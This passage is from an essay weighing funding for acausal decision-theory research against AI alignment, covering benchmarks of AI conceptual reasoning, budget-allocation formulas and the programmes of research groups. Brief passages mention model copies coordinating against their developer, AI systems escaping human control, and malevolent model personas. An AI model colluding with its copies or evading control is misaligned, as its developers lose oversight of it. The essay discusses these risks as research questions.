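Dai accepts that AI systems could make terrible mistakes about these questions, but disagrees about the remedy. Dai told Nguyen in 2024 that humans are unlikely to solve decision theory in time, and that a philosophically competent AI should therefore solve it fully before deciding whether or how to practise ECL.

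Dai's other writing shows the same caution. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that the strongest conclusion from philosophy so far is that we are still very far from knowing the right decision theory and values. Dai therefore prioritizes preserving "normative option value", which means keeping open the possibility of finding out. In a discussion of whether to pause AI development, Dai argued for ending a first pause only once people know how to build aligned AI that is philosophically and strategically competent.

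In a 2024 reply, Nguyen largely agreed with Dai and said the existing ideas for interventions didn't excite her, partly because she lacked technical expertise. She added that people didn't have great ideas for aligning AI at the beginning either. Her first suggestion was to use benchmarks to study how training changes models' views, so that developers could prevent accidental biases. She had no idea how much such biases would matter. As she understands it, evolution should have favoured CDT in the long run, yet plenty of humans reject it.

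She also suggested looking for properties of a good decision theory that we can be confident about, such as how it should handle a particular problem, without choosing a whole theory. Beyond "probably not CDT", she didn't claim to know which theory is right. Her position is therefore close to Dai's, and they differ mainly on how much to nudge AI systems towards particular conclusions. That depends on whether a civilisation that solves alignment would eventually correct a bad start by itself.

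The team's later work has moved in Dai's direction. In a progress update, Nguyen explained that many of their most promising plans involve acausal research with AI assistants, so they had begun to measure and improve conceptual reasoning, by which they mean reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can look up or test.

Their main dataset, LMCA, contains 560 statements or essays and 1,461 arguments against them. Models judge the arguments, on the principle that people can often agree on whether an argument is good even when they can't agree on the conclusion. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. A second benchmark, ACCoRD, tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, separate copies of the model are asked how likely A is and how likely A and B are together, and the second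 number should never be higher than the first.

Cooper and colleagues combine these with the capability questions from DTBench into an index on which random guessing scores 0 and the best achievable score is about 91. In August 2026, the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team expected models to start approaching the limit on LMCA about a year later.

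If that trend continues, AI systems may soon judge philosophical arguments about as well as the people who built the test, which strengthens the case for leaving acausal questions to those systems. But LMCA measures agreement with a few people, and Cooper rated nearly all the arguments herself. Those who rated the same arguments agreed closely, but they could share blind spots that a model trained to match them would also learn.

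Training may also teach models less than the scores suggest. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that simple additional training made a model better at judging arguments, but mostly at recognising poor ones, many of them written by other models. An AI that can reject bad arguments would already be a useful assistant, but Dai wants to trust AI with the harder task of noticing that an argument about distant agents is wrong when it has convinced every human who has read it.

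## How should a research portfolio be divided?

A funder who thinks a few acausal questions need early answers still has to decide how much to spend on them. One approach is to measure all projects on a common scale and spend each dollar where it does the most good. Another is to give each moral outlook its own budget, so none receives all the money. Claims about enormous stakes affect spending very differently under the two approaches.

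### Equalising marginal returns

If you can compare acausal and alignment work on one scale, the best split is the one where the last dollar does equal good in both. How much each gets depends on how quickly returns diminish.

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of spending on a kind of work adds the same amount of value. Give alignment work a weight of 1 and acausal work a weight of w. If you spend x on alignment and y on acausal research, the total value is

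ln x + w ln y.

An extra dollar adds 1/x if spent on preventing near-term catastrophe and w/y if spent on acausal research. The best split makes these equal, so y = wx. The shares are then proportional to the weights, and acausal research gets w/(1 + w) of the budget. If w is Christiano's guess of 5 to 10 percent, that share is 4.8 to 9.1 percent, or $480,000 to $910,000 of a $10 million budget.

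Other assumptions about returns give quite different shares. Karnofsky guessed in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that in causes such as AI risk, once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If that holds at every level of spending, returns grow roughly with the 0.3 power of spending, and the ratio of the two budgets is w¹·⁴³. If returns grow with the square root of spending, the ratio is w².

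| Weight of acausal work relative to alignment | Share with logarithmic returns | Share if ten times the money does twice the good | Share with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.8 percent | 1.4 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.1 percent | 3.6 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 16 percent | 13.8 percent | 6.8 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 100 times as much | 99.0 percent | 99.9 percent | 99.99 percent |

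The last row shows how easily large claimed stakes can distort the result of this rule. A funder persuaded that acausal work matters a hundred times as much as alignment would give it nearly the whole budget. The funder could cap the weight, but the cap would then determine the split.

These shares are for everyone's spending combined, so a small donor shouldn't copy them. Suppose others already spend $20 million on alignment and $100,000 on acausal research. With a 5 percent weight on acausal research and logarithmic returns, the next dollar does about ten times as much good there as in alignment, so someone with $100,000 to give should spend it all on acausal research. However, logarithmic returns are least believable when spending is close to zero. They imply that the first dollar is infinitely valuable, so any idea with a weight above zero deserves some money. Money actually achieves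 little until there is a capable person and a question they can make progress on.

The weight also doesn't suit this calculation, because Christiano was comparing complete answers to the two problems, and the formula needs the value of doubling the work on each. Suppose complete answers about ECL are worth a tenth as much as complete answers about alignment, and doubling alignment spending gets us 5 percent of the way to complete answers. If doubling the acausal budget gets us 1 percent of the way, the correct weight is 2 percent. If it gets us 10 percent of the way, because so few people have tried, the weight is 20 percent and the acausal share is about 17 percent. Christiano later thought both figures behind his guess were too low, and doubling them gives the 16 percent in the table.

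### Budgets based on credibility

Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed putting significant resources behind every worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One of his arguments still assumes that the good done under different worldviews can be measured on a common scale. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any other. If spending ten times as much on a worldview only doubles the good done, then spending the whole budget on the best one achieves 10 units, while dividing it equally achieves 5 + 9, or 14.

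On those assumptions, concentrating the money is better if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky acknowledged that this argument no longer supports diversification if one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better. Some people claim that acausal value offers such opportunities.

His other main argument doesn't need a common scale. People with different values who don't yet know how much money each will have might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the rest will fund everyone's most important causes until returns diminish sharply. The rich person's own cause would lose about half of what it could have had, and the other causes would gain far more. This is the same kind of bargain as the one between civilisations that don't yet know which of them will align their AI.

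According to *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) generally divides money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard. Its four worldviews centre on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. None of them is about distant agents, so acausal research would presumably have to compete for the catastrophic risk budget, and the funder would still have to compare it with alignment.

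If a funder sets budgets by credibility alone, a group can't get more money by claiming that the stakes are higher, but it can still gain by persuading the funder to treat its idea as a separate worldview. Karnofsky (2018), however, in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, suggested considering the "total value at stake" according to each worldview as well as its credibility.

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) points out that fixed budgets can also lead a funder to miss changes that would be better for everyone. Suppose the safety budget pays for a decision theorist who is mediocre at safety research, and the acausal budget pays for a programmer who is mediocre at decision theory. Both programmes would gain from swapping them, but nobody would notice without comparing the two budgets.

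### A parliament that can trade

The moral parliament that Dai and Christiano debated allows such trades. Suppose 10 percent of a funder's delegates care mainly about distant agents. They could give up their say over engineering grants if the funder agreed to hire two decision theorists, or in return for influence over how developers train AI systems to reason about copies of themselves. The other delegates would lose little by agreeing. Newberry and Ord stress that a theory can't gain influence in such a parliament by treating every decision as momentous.

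But a parliament can contradict itself. Suppose three equally large groups of delegates rank three grants as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Monitoring AI | Decision theory | AI philosophy |
| **Group 2** | Decision theory | AI philosophy | Monitoring AI |
| **Group 3** | AI philosophy | Monitoring AI | Decision theory |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer monitoring to decision theory, two thirds prefer decision theory to AI philosophy, and two thirds prefer AI philosophy to monitoring. A funder who compares the grants two at a time could keep switching between them without ever settling on one. Newberry and Ord note that deciding everything at once would prevent this but make the decision too complicated to be useful. They regard some inconsistency as almost unavoidable if fanaticism is to be avoided.

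The parliament also only partly limits Pascal's mugging. Suppose total utilitarians hold 30 percent of the seats and always maximise expected value. A one in a billion chance of a large enough acausal payoff would determine how all of them vote. The mugger could therefore get the utilitarians' 30 percent of the budget, but couldn't get the other 70 percent by promising a larger payoff.

### Work that could do harm

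A more cautious rule is to fund only work that we have reason to think does more good than harm. Suppose a successful project would do either good or an equal amount of harm. If both are equally likely, its expected value is zero. If the chance of doing good is 60 percent, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or a fifth of what it would be if success were certain to do good.

This rule would probably exclude attempts to make a misaligned AI more willing to bargain, since that could also make it easier to threaten. The rule is more favorable to research that helps people judge such a plan before anyone carries it out. Large claimed stakes can distort this rule too, but in the opposite direction, because an opponent can block a project by describing one sufficiently terrible possibility. Applied strictly, the rule would also exclude much of AI safety research, because DiGiovanni's argument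 about consequences we haven't thought of applies there as well. A funder therefore has to decide how specific and likely a harm must be before it counts.

Dividing the money between opposing projects is no solution. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor, Jane, torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes having children. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel. Malaria nets do some good according to both theories, so the paper argues that she should spend everything on those. Similarly, a funder who can't decide whether AI systems should favour EDT shouldn't pay one team to make them favour it and another to make them reject it. People on both sides could support making AI systems better at judging the arguments.

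### Comparing alignment with cooperation

Soto published a more detailed comparison in 2024, based on work done during a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk. It compares alignment with cooperative AI, which tries to help AI systems reach agreements and avoid costly conflicts. Most of that work would be useful without any acausal influence. The first of two posts, *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions*, largely reproduces an unpublished model by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook. It considers three ways to influence an AI:

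- make it more likely to share our values
- make it more cooperative if it does share them
- make it more cooperative if it doesn't

The AI will have to deal with other powerful agents, perhaps on Earth or from other planets. Let b measure how well this bargaining goes for agents who share our values, from 0 to 1. The expected value of the future is then

b × (value if bargaining goes as well as possible) + (1 − b) × (value if it goes as badly as possible).

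Alignment work increases the share of agents that have our values, which can change all three quantities, while cooperation work changes only b. If agents are no more likely to deal with others who share their values than with anyone else, cooperation work should focus on whichever kind of AI we are more likely to build, one that shares our values or one that doesn't. For example, if there is a 30 percent chance that our AI will share our values, and both kinds of cooperation work are equally easy, work on AI that doesn't share them is about 2.3 times as valuable as work on AI that does.

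The model assumes that every extra hour of research achieves as much as the last. We can therefore use it to rank ways of spending the next dollar, but not to decide how to divide a large budget. Soto defends the assumption by arguing that we can't tell in advance when a breakthrough will come, but it works less well for engineering projects that need a minimum amount of effort to produce anything.

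Soto's second post adds ECL. Our choice is now evidence of what other civilisations do, so the model needs to know what share of them have our values. Let c be that share, F the share of AIs with our values, and p the chance that any civilisation succeeds at alignment. Soto assumes that when a civilisation with other values fails, its AI has our values by accident with probability F. That gives

F = cp + (1 − c)(1 − p)F.

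If 5 percent of AIs have our values and half of all civilisations succeed at alignment, c is about 5.3 percent. Suppose we work on making misaligned AI cooperative, and this makes civilisations with our values one percentage point more likely to do the same, and others 0.1 points more likely. The others are a tenth as correlated with us, but there are 18 times as many of them, so they provide about 63 percent of the evidential effect.

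Alignment work benefits less from civilisations with other values, because if they succeed at alignment, their AIs will have their values, not ours. ECL therefore tends to favour cooperation work in this model, unless our influence on those civilisations is negligible, as DiGiovanni and Buhler suspect.

Soto also counts the alignment effort lost if other civilisations follow us into cooperation work. Our estimates of how well they will do at alignment presumably already assume that they put some effort into it, so the model treats each unit of evidence that they do one of the three kinds of work as half a unit of evidence against their doing each of the other two.

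Soto found that small correlations dominated the calculation less than expected, but still decided the result for many combinations of inputs. In more complicated versions of the model, cooperation work was competitive with alignment if the inputs allowed for reasonable uncertainty. Strong opinions about a few inputs, such as how AI systems come to have their values, could change the result drastically. Soto did not publish the details of those versions, and doubts that our choice to do one kind of work is strong enough evidence about anyone else's choice. One reader complained that the first three paragraphs of the first post gave basically no idea which interventions Soto wanted to evaluate. The model supports considering cooperation work alongside alignment, but doesn't show that any particular project deserves funding.

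### What funders do

Spending on acausal research is far below what most of these calculations suggest. The proposal by Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen raised $80,050, according to the transaction record on Nguyen's Manifund page, in two gifts of $30,000, two of $10,000 and one of $50. The team planned to spend it mainly on Cooper's salary.

One of the donors was Thomas Larsen, a regranter who decides how to give away part of Manifund's money. In comments on Manifund, he called the project very promising because the team seemed to include some of the clearest thinkers in the world on acausal interactions and everyone he had asked spoke well of them. Neither reason involves multiplying a small probability by an enormous payoff. His main concern was that the subject is extremely difficult, which made zero progress "somewhat likely". He also thought that progress might be harmful, but trusted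 this team to consider that carefully.

Larsen added that Open Philanthropy didn't fund this type of work, but later corrected this to Good Ventures, which has provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy could still recommend such projects to other donors, but that leaves a much smaller pool of money. Other donors may find unusually good opportunities there if Good Ventures has reasons for not funding the work that are unrelated to how much good it does, but they should be more cautious if the reason is that the work looks unpromising. Larsen took the lack of funding as a reason to give, and later donated the rest of his regranting budget because fewer people had contributed than he expected.

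In 2016, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk. If a field received $20 million a year, a 5 percent share would be $1 million, and $80,050 would be 0.4 percent. AI safety has grown a lot since then, so $80,050 is now a smaller share. Universities and other organisations also pay people who work on the subject.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is one of those organisations. Its aim is to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *2023 Fundraiser* argued that if ECL is right, it becomes much more important for AI systems to cooperate well with agents who have different values, even if those systems are aligned. Its research has since moved towards subjects that matter whether or not ECL is right. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists two programmes:

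- **Model personas:** experiments on how training gives language models undesirable personalities, with a new focus on malevolent ones.
- **Safe Pareto improvements:** changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every side at least as well off, such as the surrogate goals described earlier. The group has tested whether models make commitments that would rule out such changes, and is building a benchmark of how well they reason about them.

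Some acausal work continues alongside these. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), staff summarised earlier internal work on an "overseer's manual" for preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade, and studied when attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might backfire. The group sought $400,000 for 2026 to pay for, among other things, several new researchers and someone to coordinate work on acausal safety. It lists Open Philanthropy as an institutional donor, so a major funder can support an organisation that does some acausal research, even if Good Ventures won't pay for a project devoted to it.

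### Scarce people and reputations

The main constraint may be a shortage of researchers rather than money. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen knew of nobody else working on their problem even close to full-time. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that very limited capacity is holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements. It ran a four-week course in August 2026 to find more people with backgrounds in fields such as game theory, mathematics, economics, decision theory, formal philosophy and theoretical physics.

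Many people with that training could also do conceptual work on alignment. If 20 people can do both and one moves to acausal research, alignment loses 5 percent of that group, even if the salary is a tiny fraction of the safety budget. A funder should therefore consider what each person would otherwise do. Alignment loses much less when a decision theorist would otherwise return to academic philosophy than when someone would have led a team studying deception in AI models.

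Acausal research can also harm a funder's reputation, because it sounds strange to most people. If an $80,000 grant made other donors give 1 percent less to a safety field that receives $20 million, the field would lose $200,000, two and a half times the grant. Nobody has measured this effect, but people in the field behave as though it matters. Because their work is so esoteric, Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen didn't plan to publicise it widely. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk put most of its research effort into an "externally legible" programme of experiments on language models, partly to build a reputation with AI companies and government institutes.

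Keeping research private also prevents outsiders from correcting its mistakes, and this subject already lacks experiments that would reveal them. The team offered its detailed case for urgency only to individuals who asked for it, so the case is hard for other funders to judge.

### Work that serves both aims

Projects that serve both aims avoid much of this conflict. Suppose an acausal project is worth a tenth as much as a safety project of the same cost. A joint project that achieves 95 percent of the safety benefit and 80 percent of the acausal benefit is then worth 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 1.03 times as much as the pure safety project. If it achieved less than 92 percent of the safety benefit, the pure safety project would be better. At this weight, acausal benefits can decide between two similar safety projects, but they don't justify choosing one that is much worse for safety.

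Improving AI systems' conceptual reasoning is a promising candidate. Nguyen's team began this work to support acausal research, but expects it to help other areas of AI safety more than it speeds up AI development. Safety researchers also need help with questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether an argument that a system is safe has a hidden gap. Dai would count such work as building philosophical competence, provided the systems can find mistakes their users have missed.

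Work on cooperative AI may have both near-term and acausal value. Millions of conversations may run on the same model, so its choices across them are correlated in an ordinary way. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen suggest that a model should consider what would happen if every copy gave the same recommendation. For example, if a chatbot sends everyone who asks down the same quiet side road, that road will become congested. A model that reasons this way would be more useful today and better prepared for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), although the same habit could help copies of a model work together against their developer.

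Some properties would be valuable even in an AI that escaped human control. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* suggests trying to prevent such systems from having terrible values, and making them treat any aliens they meet well. It also mentions "weird acausal reasons" for wanting this. Some of these properties might be about as easy to instil as obedience. If so, developers could try for several at once, hoping that at least one would survive if control failed.

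### When to change the share

The share of the budget that goes to acausal research should change as people learn more. The table shows the effect of each finding separately, starting from a share of 9.1 percent, which results from a weight of 10 percent and logarithmic returns.

| Finding | New weight | New share |
|---|---|---|
| There is an 80 percent chance that our successors will do the work equally well and in time | 2 percent | 2 percent |
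| Successful work has only a 60 percent chance of doing good, and otherwise does equal harm | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Early training fixes AI systems' decision theory for good, which triples the value of early work | 30 percent | 23 percent |
| We have almost no influence on agents with other values | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Experiments can provide evidence for the first and third findings. Researchers could take a model that training has pushed towards CDT, train it further on ordinary tasks, and see whether the change persists. If it fades, as the Kimi researchers suspect it might, the work is less urgent. If it survives several rounds of training and spreads to a successor trained on the first model's output, a larger share is easier to justify. If AI systems scored better on unfamiliar philosophical arguments, the case for leaving the theory to them would be stronger.

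No experiment can measure our influence on distant agents, and the chance of doing harm depends on the project. A funder could start with a small team and the experiments on training, and pay for attempts to change AI systems' attitudes only if the team can explain why the change would probably do more good than harm. The budget should also grow only as more researchers become available. If the only researchers available would otherwise do excellent alignment work, a larger acausal budget could reduce the total value of the portfolio, even when the formula implies a larger one.
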